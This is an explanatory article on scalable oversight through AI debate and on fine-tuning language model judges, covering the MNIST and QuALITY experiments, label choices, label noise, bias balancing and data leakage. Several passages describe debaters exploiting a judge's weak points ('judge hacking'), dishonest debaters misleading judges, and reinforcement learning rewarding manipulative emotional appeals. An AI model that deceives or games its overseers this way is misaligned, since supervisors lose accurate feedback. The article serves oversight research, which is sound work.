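# Fine-tuning language model judges on debate transcripts and verdicts

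## What a debate judge does and why researchers train one

Debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot easily check. Two language models argue for opposing answers, or one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, and a judge decides which side is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure to address what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system more capable than the people overseeing it. The judge may be a person or a language model. Researchers can train a language model judge on collected debates paired with either the correct answers or human judges' verdicts.

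The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the debater with the true answer should usually win, and training models to win debates should push them towards true answers. Irving and colleagues used an example about counting primes to show how little the judge might have to do. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again identifies the part she miscounted, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge then adds up a few figures and checks that number.

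In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. The same judge can decide only questions in NP, a class contained in PSPACE, if it checks a single proposed answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy. Arguments in ordinary language rarely divide so cleanly into separate parts, and in most experiments with language models the judge reads and weighs the whole exchange.

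### A debate about a story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes several debates in full. One is about a science-fiction story, and the question is who the character Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. Both answers describe her as the friend and neighbour of another character, Eddie. In Answer A, she joins him on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but eat lunch together. In Answer B, she joins him on a hike and he teaches her about isotopes along the way.

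Debater A quoted lines in which the two search for uranium and then unpack their sandwiches. Debater B quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive. A replied that this explanation comes later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B answered that the hike was still an educational journey. After three rounds, a human judge who had not read the story chose A with 85% confidence because the talk about isotopes seemed to have happened at dinner.

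The debaters are the two models. The transcript is the question and all the speeches, as the judge sees them. The verdict is the answer the judge chooses, here with a confidence attached. A was also the gold label, the answer known to be correct, so this verdict counts as correct. Judge accuracy is the share of debates where the verdict matches the gold label.

The gold label and the human verdict do not always agree. In one published debate, the question was what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier. The story contains two lines of dialogue, one about sourcing protein and one about scouting for thrill-seeking tourists, and only the first is Paul's. Each debater quoted one line and attributed it to him. The debater with the correct answer kept repeating the quotation but never supplied the surrounding text that would have shown who was speaking. The human judge chose the wrong answer, with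 55% confidence. Anyone who trains a model judge on that transcript has to decide whether to teach it the gold label or the human verdict.

### Comparison cases and measures of strength

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this comparison, to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the method rewards whatever sounds true, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half the time. The study used human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, and human judges. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and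 74% accurate with consultancy.

A second control is the blind judge, which sees the question and the answers but no debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, blind language model judges were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing between two answers. Consultancy raised that to 54% and debate to 76%. The three figures for human judges were 60%, 78% and 88%. The blind judge is arguably the more demanding control. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, pointed out that consultancy is probably easy to beat, since half of all consultants argue for a false answer.

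Debaters also differ in strength. Self-play means training or testing a debater against a copy of itself, so neither side has the better model. Best-of-N means sampling N speeches and keeping the one a scoring model rates highest. This makes a debater more persuasive without changing its weights, and researchers often use it instead of training because it takes less compute.

Elo is a rating of strength computed from wins and losses, borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

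1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 200-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, so Elo ratings require no gold labels and measure success with a particular judge. Khan and colleagues found that different judges produced different ratings from the same matches.

In self-play with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, because stronger debaters gained more when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The debate result is the main experimental reason to hope that rewarding debaters for winning will also favour the truth. However, it comes from one dataset and from debaters strengthened with best-of-N and similar methods, not trained on the judge's verdicts.

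### Debaters who know more and debaters who reason better

That dataset is QuALITY, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test reading comprehension on long texts. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the writers of its multiple-choice questions had read the whole passage. Annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, while people with enough time answered 93.5% correctly.

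Researchers show the story to the debaters but hide it from the judge, who learns about it only from speeches and short quotations. Khan and colleagues use software to check each quotation against the text and mark it as verified or unverified, and they instruct the judge to trust only the verified ones. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions about little-known science fiction. Their judges were close to undecided before the debates began, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. A round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. When such a judge reaches the right answer, the reasons for it almost certainly came from the debate.

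How much the judge can see appears to matter. Earlier debates on QuALITY, in which the judge could read the story for a limited time, had not helped. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that Michael and colleagues attributed their own better result to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a wider gap in information between the debaters, who had the story, and the judges, who had none of it.

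Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters more information but not better reasoning, and future AI systems may surpass their supervisors mainly in reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In tests on hidden stories, the debaters' advantage is knowing the story, whereas in mathematics everyone can read the problem, so any advantage the debaters have is in solving it.

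A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. When the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not, judges did better with a debate than without one. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from the debate.

More recent work has concentrated on the second kind. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed a weaker judge the problem and a stronger model's answer, and tested whether a critic's arguments improve the judge's decision on that answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on competition-style mathematics with a smaller model as judge. That judge could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. The debaters started slightly below that level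 and soon exceeded it. Such a judge may reach a correct verdict by solving the problem itself and ignoring the debate, so high accuracy is weaker evidence about the debate in mathematics than in tasks where the judge cannot see the story being debated.

### The first trained judge

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers learned during its original training. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen collection of examples, adjusting the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the desired ones. For a debate judge, each example is a transcript, and the desired output is the correct answer or the answer a human judge chose.

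The first trained debate judge was a small image classifier, much simpler than a language model. In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained one version of the judge to name the digit from six pixels, chosen at random from those that were not black, and a second version to name it from four. On test images, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. Its weights stayed fixed after training.

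In the debate, two players saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, up to the same total of six or four. They could not misreport a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose pixels that made a 5 look like a 6. The players were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried thousands of continuations before each move. In the main version, both players declared their digit before the first move, and the player whose digit the judge scored higher won. In a harder version, the dishonest player declared nothing and won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

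| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, no digit declared | Debate, digits declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Accounts of this experiment usually cite the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures measure somewhat different things. Without a debate, the judge picks one of ten digits, while with declared digits it only compares two. This difference is partly offset because the experimenters tried all nine possible lies on each image and counted a win for the dishonest player if any succeeded. The middle column is a closer comparison because the judge still chooses among ten digits. Debate helps there too, by about 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11 with four.

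This judge was trained only on random pixels, but in debates it had to judge pixels picked by two players, one trying to inform it and the other trying to mislead it. Such a difference between training and use is called distribution shift, and the judge's mistakes changed with it. Its mistakes on random pixels followed no clear pattern, but in debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The search programs had found the judge's weak points, an early, small example of what later work calls judge hacking.

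Irving and colleagues did not train the judge and the players together because the experimenter would have to know the true answer to correct the judge during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows it. Later researchers have taken a different view. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports on a New York University and Anthropic research agenda that includes a plan for a judge that learns alongside the debaters.

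### What a trained judge is for

Researchers can use a trained judge in place of human judges, who are slow. Khan and colleagues gathered 6,476 human judgements, which took annotators over a thousand hours, and the final test of 47 questions per judge ran for four weeks. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and made about five million model calls. A team that can test a new debate format in an afternoon will try more formats, and it can still bring in people to confirm the results or to judge when it trains a model for actual use.

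The other use is to supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds that score well. For debaters, the score comes from the judge's verdict. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge gave eight verdicts on every debate, and each debater's reward was the share in its favour. No group of people could supply that many verdicts throughout training. Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2018 and suggested training models to predict human verdicts, assuming that judging a debate is easier than debating and so takes less data to learn. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, also named humans, or models trained on sparse human judgements, as the eventual judges.

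A judge that stands in for people should decide as they would, including when they would be wrong, or the research will not carry over to human judges. A judge that supplies reward should instead find the right answer, and keep finding it as the debaters learn which speeches it rewards.

Neither use requires fine-tuning. Researchers can give an ordinary language model a transcript and written instructions, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026 with a publicly available model. But such judges have known faults. Khan and colleagues found that theirs favoured longer arguments and was sensitive to the order of the debaters, so they capped the length of speeches and ran each judgement twice, with the order reversed the second time. Michael (2024) recalled in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the language model judge in Khan and colleagues' study sided with the consultant about 90% of the time,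 although the consultant was right only half the time. In follow-up work, Michael and two colleagues trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such faults may arise because developers tune language models mostly to answer questions directly, not to judge debates. They proposed fine-tuning judges on that task.

Fine-tuning usually makes a judge more accurate on debates similar to those in the training set. The judge might learn to check whether a quotation supports the claim built on it, or it might learn that one particular debater model writes longer sentences when it defends a false answer. Both habits would improve its accuracy on new transcripts from the same debaters, but the second would be useless once the debaters changed, as they do throughout reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the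 judge has become better at finding the truth or only at judging debates like those it was trained on.

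## Choosing the labels: correct answers, human verdicts or human reasoning

Besides the gold label and the human verdict, researchers can train a judge model on the human judge's written reasons. From the Tangier debate, a model trained on the gold label would learn that Paul was looking for protein. One trained on the verdict would learn that he was scouting for tourists or, if the researchers keep the human judge's confidence, that there is a 55% chance he was. One trained on the written reasons would learn to write out the judge's mistaken reasoning and then give the same wrong answer.

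Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises a log loss. If the model gives answer A the probability p, its loss is −log p when the label is A and −log(1 − p) when the label is B. Suppose that A is the label for a share q of the transcripts that look alike to the model. Its average loss on them is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. With gold labels, the model therefore learns how often an answer is correct given such a transcript. With verdicts, it learns how often a human would choose that answer after reading the transcript. With written reasons, it learns a probability for each successive word, and so learns to produce text that a human judge might have written.

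| Label | What the judge learns to estimate | Where researchers can get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | The probability that an answer is correct | Questions that somebody can already answer | Missing for the questions that most need oversight |
| Human verdict | The probability that a human would choose an answer | Any question on which people have judged debates | Includes the errors people share |
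| Human reasoning | The words a human would write | Debates whose judges explained themselves | Good imitation need not lead to good decisions |

Michael and colleagues proposed training on gold labels, on human judges' probabilities, or on a mixture of the two. They suggested considering human verdicts even where gold labels exist, because their stories are in the public domain and a language model may have been pretrained on them. Fine-tuning on gold labels would then reward the model for remembering the story. Human judges who have never read the story must decide from the debate alone, so a model that learns to predict their verdicts may rely more on the arguments, although Michael and colleagues doubted that this would fully solve the problem.

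Researchers can also reward a judge for reasoning that it writes itself, which is a matter for reinforcement learning.

### Why gold labels run out

In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said the work aimed to use language models to answer factual questions "no human could otherwise answer". Nobody can write gold labels for such questions. Khan and colleagues likewise start from the problem that labels in specialised fields already require experts, and that once models know more than those experts, there is no ground truth to train on.

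Researchers therefore experiment on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not, such as those in QuALITY. Bowman also described GPQA, a set of questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. A second specialist could answer them, but people from other sciences struggled even with a search engine and tens of minutes. Both sets have gold labels only because people with the relevant knowledge worked out the answers first.

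Researchers can train a judge on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to questions without known answers. In Bowman's outline, the judge learns whether it was right only "in a training domain". *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes testing this approach by training a debater and a judge on several tasks with known answers, then moving to a new task, freezing the judge and continuing to train the debater. The new task would also have gold labels, but researchers would use them only to check whether the judge's verdicts became reliable. The update named a shortage of suitable tasks as the main obstacle.

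The alternative is to collect human verdicts on the new questions, since people can judge a debate on any subject, whether or not anyone knows the answer. Michael and colleagues recommended adding fresh human verdicts as the subjects change and the debaters improve. This works only if people judge well on those subjects, which researchers can confirm only where gold labels exist. Recruiting judges is also difficult, because they must not know the answer beforehand and should know little about the subject, but they learn about it as they work.

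Gold labels can be unreliable because a person decides each one, and the question may be badly written. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate how correct each official answer was. The debaters rated 10% as completely ambiguous and 3% as probably or definitely wrong. The researchers estimated from these ratings that a perfect judge would agree with the official answers about 92.5% of the time. They told their human judges to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so on a poor question the judge had to guess what the writer had in mind, and a model trained on these labels learns to do the same.

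### A collection of debates with human judges

Michael and colleagues gathered their debates at New York University between February and August 2023 and released them for training models. The 413 sessions comprise 154 debates and 96 consultancies argued by humans, and 87 debates and 76 consultancies argued by GPT-4. Every judge was human. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

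In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation. The judge then replied with questions or comments, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to stop. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. One debate supplies a gold label, a final verdict, several earlier probabilities and some written comments, which is enough for all three kinds of training.

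The researchers ranked the judges by the score

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate).

Apart from the small penalty for length, this score is the log loss with its sign reversed. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. One who stops with 90% on one answer scores −0.15 if that answer is right and −3.3 if it is wrong. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting what they believe, so their probabilities are reasonable labels for a model trained on the same loss.

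Human verdicts are still imperfect. When judges of human debates gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time, and a model trained on those probabilities will learn the same overconfidence. Judges also differed in skill. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the whole group. Researchers who train on human verdicts must therefore decide whose to use. The participants were also unusually well prepared, because they learned the correct answer after each debate and met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong.

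At 84% accuracy, the verdict differs from the gold label in about 25 of the 154 human debates. An experiment comparing training on verdicts with training on gold labels in this collection would depend on what the model learns from those cases, because the labels are the same in the rest.

### Tuning a model on those debates

In 2024, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, a small OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on the human debates. They used 569 samples, which is more than the number of debates, so individual debates probably supplied several samples each. They put each transcript into the same prompt that their untuned judges received, after deleting the human judge's last comment. They deleted it because judges often revealed which answer they favoured, usually the correct one, and a model could have learned to copy that preference.

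When the model was trained to output a single letter, A or B, for the correct answer, its accuracy rose to about the level of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model given instructions but not fine-tuned. When it was trained to reproduce the human judge's reasoning about the answer, its accuracy fell.

Khan and colleagues suspected that deliberation is hard for language models and that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate in a way that suited it. Another possible explanation is that the human comments may be poor examples of how to reach a verdict, since judges in this collection wrote them to the debaters, often to ask for evidence. Length could also matter, because an explanation contains many more words than the verdict that follows it. The loss normally counts every word, so most of the training goes into wording and little into choosing the right answer.

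Khan and colleagues describe no version in which the model learned the human verdict as a single letter, so their experiment can't show whether the loss came entirely from imitating the human judges' reasoning or partly from the judges' mistakes. Human verdicts are still usable labels, since the judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* learned from them.

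Two cheaper methods improved the stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, without changing its weights. The first was few-shot prompting, which places solved examples in the prompt before the new case. Khan and colleagues chose three-round debates of fewer than 1,600 tokens, removed the human judge's messages and added the letter of the correct answer to each. Four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 percentage points. Adding more either didn't help or reduced accuracy, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with any number of examples. The researchers had expected debates that human judges got wrong to make better examples. Up to four of these debates worked about as well as the others, but with more than four, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy began to fall.

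The second method was to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Using three votes, each after written reasoning, raised accuracy on 400 questions by 4 points, which removed about a fifth of the errors. More votes did not raise accuracy further. This method needs no labels, but it depends on the judge being right more often than wrong on a given question. In consultancy, where judges did little better than chance, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

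In these tests, the weaker model needed tuning to benefit from labelled debates, while the stronger one could use a few of them in its prompt. The comparison covers only a handful of models from 2023, and Khan and colleagues did not report tuning GPT-4-Turbo.

### Random errors and shared errors

Some wrong labels do little harm. Suppose somebody flips 10% of the gold labels at random, and take a transcript that supports answer A with probability 0.95. The label will be A if A is correct and the label is intact, or if A is wrong and the label has flipped:

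0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86.

The model learns 86% instead of 95%, and still prefers A. In general, if p is the true probability and ε the share of flipped labels, the model learns

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels makes the judge less confident, but it still favors the same answer as long as ε is below one half. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5. With 10% of labels flipped, the judge never learns to go above 90% or below 10%. Researchers who know ε can recover the original probability p from the judge's probability p′ by calculating p = (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). They will also need more data. Flipping 10% of labels shrinks every distance from 50% by a fifth, so detecting the same difference as reliably takes about 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many examples.

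Human errors are different when they depend on something in the transcript. Suppose one debater makes an emotional appeal in 250 of 1,000 debates, and that debater has the correct answer in 125 of them and the wrong answer in the other 125. The appeal persuades the human judges in 100 of the 125 debates where that debater is wrong. They judge every other debate correctly, so 10% of the labels are again wrong.

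In the 250 debates with an appeal, the debater who made it was correct in 125 (50%) but won the verdict in 225 (90%). A judge trained on gold labels learns that the appeal isn't evidence for either side, while one trained on the verdicts learns to follow it even when the rest of the transcript favours the other debater. Collecting ten times as many debates would not help, because the debater with the appeal would still win 90% of the Verdicts in debates that have one. The correction formula also fails, because it assumes the same error rate in every debate, and here the verdicts are wrong in 80% of the debates where the appeal supports a false answer and in none of the others.

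A researcher who knew only that 10% of the labels were wrong could not tell the two cases apart. In the second case, a debater with a false answer wins 80% of the time if it makes the appeal and never wins otherwise, so reinforcement learning would soon teach it to make the appeal whenever its answer was wrong.

Real judges make errors of both kinds. Michael and colleagues read the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the causes, sometimes several for one debate. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, a lapse of attention that may be fairly random. But in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, in 13% the judge read too much into the honest debater's style, and in 8% rhetoric swayed the judge. These percentages come from about two dozen debates, so the last two represent only two or three cases each. A model is unlikely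 to learn such habits from so few cases, but it could learn them from a much larger collection with the same kinds of error.

Researchers can improve the labels by dropping verdicts that the human judges were unsure about. When Khan and colleagues excluded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%, compared with 88% on all of them. This filter removes many mistakes, but it keeps those that people made confidently and discards the hard debates from which a model judge might learn most.

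### Whether models revise their judgments as people do

Many experiments use an untuned model in place of human judges. In a 2023 talk, Bowman called language model judges "likely a good proxy for humans during training". But Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that their team was looking into training its model judges to be better proxies for human judges.

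*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people and untuned models as judges of the same kind of debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known technical subjects. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds. The researchers withheld no information from the judges, whose only disadvantage was what they did not already know. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so the researchers could count how many errors the debate corrected and how many correct judges it misled.

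Of the 507 people in the study, 92 judged an ordinary debate alone. The table compares them with Claude Sonnet 4, which judged both without special instructions and with instructions that assigned it a general belief about the subject. That belief was correct in half of the cases and mistaken in the other half, so that the model would start out wrong about as often as right.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
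|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | 52.3% | 50.8% | 6.3% | 7.8% |

The improvement among humans is statistically significant (p = .028), while Claude's fall from 85.3% narrowly misses significance (p = .068). The debates misled people and Claude at the same rate. Of the 38 people who were right at first, 4 (10.5%) changed to the wrong answer, and Claude did so in 17 of the 162 cases (10.5%) where it was right at first. The last two columns don't show this because they are shares of all judgments, and the two groups differed greatly in initial accuracy.

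People corrected their errors more often than Claude did, fixing 19 of 54 (35%) compared with Claude's 5 of 28 (18%). This difference explains only part of the contrast, because people who started at 85.3% and changed their minds at the human rates would also have lost accuracy, ending at about 81.5%. Claude may also have corrected a smaller share of its errors because the questions it got wrong were the hardest ones.

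The condition with assigned beliefs is a fairer comparison, since Claude started near 50%. Debate still did not help, as Claude corrected 13% of its errors and abandoned 15% of its correct answers. People who began with a mistaken general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, while Claude with an assigned mistaken belief went from 13% to 8%. But Claude was told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for good reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of its resistance may come from obeying the first instruction.

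The paper's title is also broader than its results. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but GPT-5.2 barely changed. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialist checked them. The questions tested factual knowledge rather than long reasoning, so the results may not carry over to harder tasks.

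*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) supports the human side of the finding. In that study, people with differing prior beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy was followed by a slight fall, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy did not help people in Carro and colleagues' study either, though it raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%.

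A model that stands in for people needs to match more than their overall accuracy. GPT-4o with assigned beliefs finished at 60.9%, close to people's 57.6%, but it started 12 points higher than they did and gained less than half as much. After a debate, people's average confidence also rose from 58% to 68%, while that of Claude with assigned beliefs fell from 85% to 81%. An experimenter who used Claude Sonnet 4 to test whether this debate format helps people would have concluded that it does not.

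None of these models had been trained on human verdicts, so the study does not show whether such tuning would make them better proxies for human judges. Researchers can test this by giving the tuned model and a group of people the same new debates, then comparing their verdicts and changes of mind for each debate.

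## Fine-tuning a judge by supervised learning

To fine-tune a judge by supervised learning, a researcher puts every debate transcript into the same format, balances how often each side is correct and how often each speaks first, and keeps the test stories out of the training data. The researcher then trains the model to predict the verdict and uses its token probabilities to get its verdicts on new debates. A mistake at any of these steps can make an inaccurate judge look accurate in testing.

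A well-documented example is the judge that Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned from GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model since superseded, for their 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

### Why the untuned model would not do

The team wanted to reward debaters according to the judge's confidence, so the judge had to give good probabilities as well as pick winners. GPT-4-Turbo picked winners fairly well, but the percentages it stated were too high, and the probabilities it gave to the two debaters' names clustered near 0 and 1. A judge like that gives almost the same reward to a speech that barely persuades it as to one that persuades it completely.

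GPT-4-Turbo also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, instead of the correct 50%, which limited its accuracy. Even if it had accepted every correct consultant, it would have had to accept 44% of the incorrect ones to average 72%, so its accuracy could have been at most (100 + 56)/2 = 78%. Debate would then have looked better than consultancy partly because of a fault in the judge, and Arnesen and colleagues wanted a tougher comparison.

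Earlier in the project, when each debater gave only one speech, the team had rejected open models (those whose weights anyone can download) as judges because they made too many errors. In informal tests, Llama 2 13B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 all judged little better than chance. The team suspected that the transcripts, at roughly 1,000 tokens, were too long for the weaker models. It therefore used a judge stronger than the debaters, which were built on Llama 3 8B, although debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters.

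### Formatting the transcript

The judge's prompt set out the rules of debate, the question, the answer each debater was defending, and the speeches in order. Software had already marked each quotation as genuine or invalid. The prompt called for only a debater's name and a confidence, such as "Debater_A | 91%". The team trained the judge on several wordings of the prompt so that it would not depend on one.

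The worst formatting mistake is to leave a clue to the label in the text, such as the closing comments that Khan and colleagues deleted. A model trained with those comments would do very well on validation transcripts that also contained them, but worse on debates between models, which have no human comments.

The format also has to preserve the marks on quotations. Khan and colleagues tested an untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge on debates without quotations and found that its accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. If formatting removes the marks, the judge can't tell an invented quotation from a real one.

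In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether online videos promote scams, after a "prosecution" model and a "defence" model had argued about each one. They explained in their prompt that a verified mark on a quotation shows only that the words appear in the source, and that the debater may still have misinterpreted them.

### Balancing the sides and the speaking order

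If the correct answer is labelled A in 60% of the training transcripts, the judge can lower its loss by favouring A before it considers the speeches. The imbalance multiplies the odds on A by 60/40, or 1.5. A transcript that should leave the judge undecided then gets 60% for A. One that should get only 45% for A gets 55%, since 45/55 × 1.5 is about 1.23, so the judge picks A when it should pick B. As a result, the judge is more accurate when A is correct than when B is. A test set with the same imbalance won't reveal the fault, because favouring A raises accuracy there too.

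A judge can also learn to favor the first speaker if the correct debater speaks first more often than second. Researchers have to balance the debaters' labels and speaking order separately. If debater A always speaks first, they can't tell from the results whether the judge prefers the label or the position.

The simplest remedy is to include every transcript twice, the second time with the speaking order reversed and the labels exchanged. This works when the debaters write their speeches simultaneously, as in Arnesen and colleagues' debates, where the judge saw the two debaters in random order. When the second speaker replies to the first, reversing the order would put the reply before the speech it answers, so the researcher can exchange only the labels and must balance the speaking order when generating the debates. In consultancies, half of the consultants should argue for the correct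 answer, or the judge will learn to trust or distrust consultants in general.

Balanced data matters because many models are already biased toward one position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two candidates reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of answer pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B. These were general-purpose models comparing short texts, so the rates for a judge tuned on balanced debates could be much lower.

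Reversals are also a sign that the judge can't identify the correct answer. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where order didn't change the verdict, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did.

### Keeping each story on one side of the split

QuALITY has several questions about each story, and a debate about one of them may quote a passage that answers another. If researchers divide the transcripts at random, some stories will appear in both the training and test sets, and the judge can use what it learned about them in training. The test will then overstate its accuracy on new stories. Researchers can detect this by comparing its accuracy on stories from the training set with its accuracy on new ones.

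Arnesen and colleagues trained on some human debates that came from QuALITY's validation set, which they also wanted to use for testing. They therefore removed every test question that appeared in the training transcripts or shared a story with one that did, leaving 433 questions. At that sample size, an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

Transcripts from the same debate also have to stay together. The team's 851 debate transcripts seem to come from about 430 debates, so many were probably versions of the same exchange.

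A test of a fine-tuned judge needs new questions as well as new transcripts. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics or general-knowledge question, without any debate. They tested the judges on fresh answers to the training questions and on answers to new questions. All the judges did at least somewhat worse on the new questions, although they had seen none of the answers in either test.

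Training the debaters as well creates another kind of leak. A debater may argue differently about cases it was trained on than about new ones, so a judge trained on those debates may see different arguments in use. Wang and colleagues therefore used cross-fitting. They divided their training videos into two halves, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the other half. They then trained the judge on these debates, among others. Their experiments don't show how much cross-fitting helped, because none of them compared the judge with one trained without it.

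### Training on the verdict token

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Let x be a transcript, y the token for its label, and π(y | x) the probability the model gives to that token straight after the transcript. The cross-entropy loss over N transcripts is

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This is the log loss described earlier, except that the model can also give probability to tokens other than A and B. The loss on one transcript therefore has two parts:

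−log π(y | x) = −log[π(A | x) + π(B | x)] − log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the label's share of the probability that A and B have between them. The first part falls as the model learns to reply with A or B and nothing else, and the second falls as it learns which one to choose.

Suppose an untrained judge reads a transcript labelled A and gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.05 and everything else 0.50. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.80, of which 0.69 comes from the probability placed outside A and B, and 0.11 from the choice between A and B. A steep drop in loss early in training may mean only that the judge has learned the reply format, so the second part is worth tracking separately.

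A common mistake is to compute the loss on the transcript as well as the verdict. A 1,000-token transcript then contributes 1,000 terms to the loss and the verdict only one, so the model mostly learns to write debates. The training loss falls while judge accuracy hardly changes. Wang and colleagues computed the loss only on the judge's answer, which included an explanation as well as the verdict. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge to write the winner's name and then a percentage.

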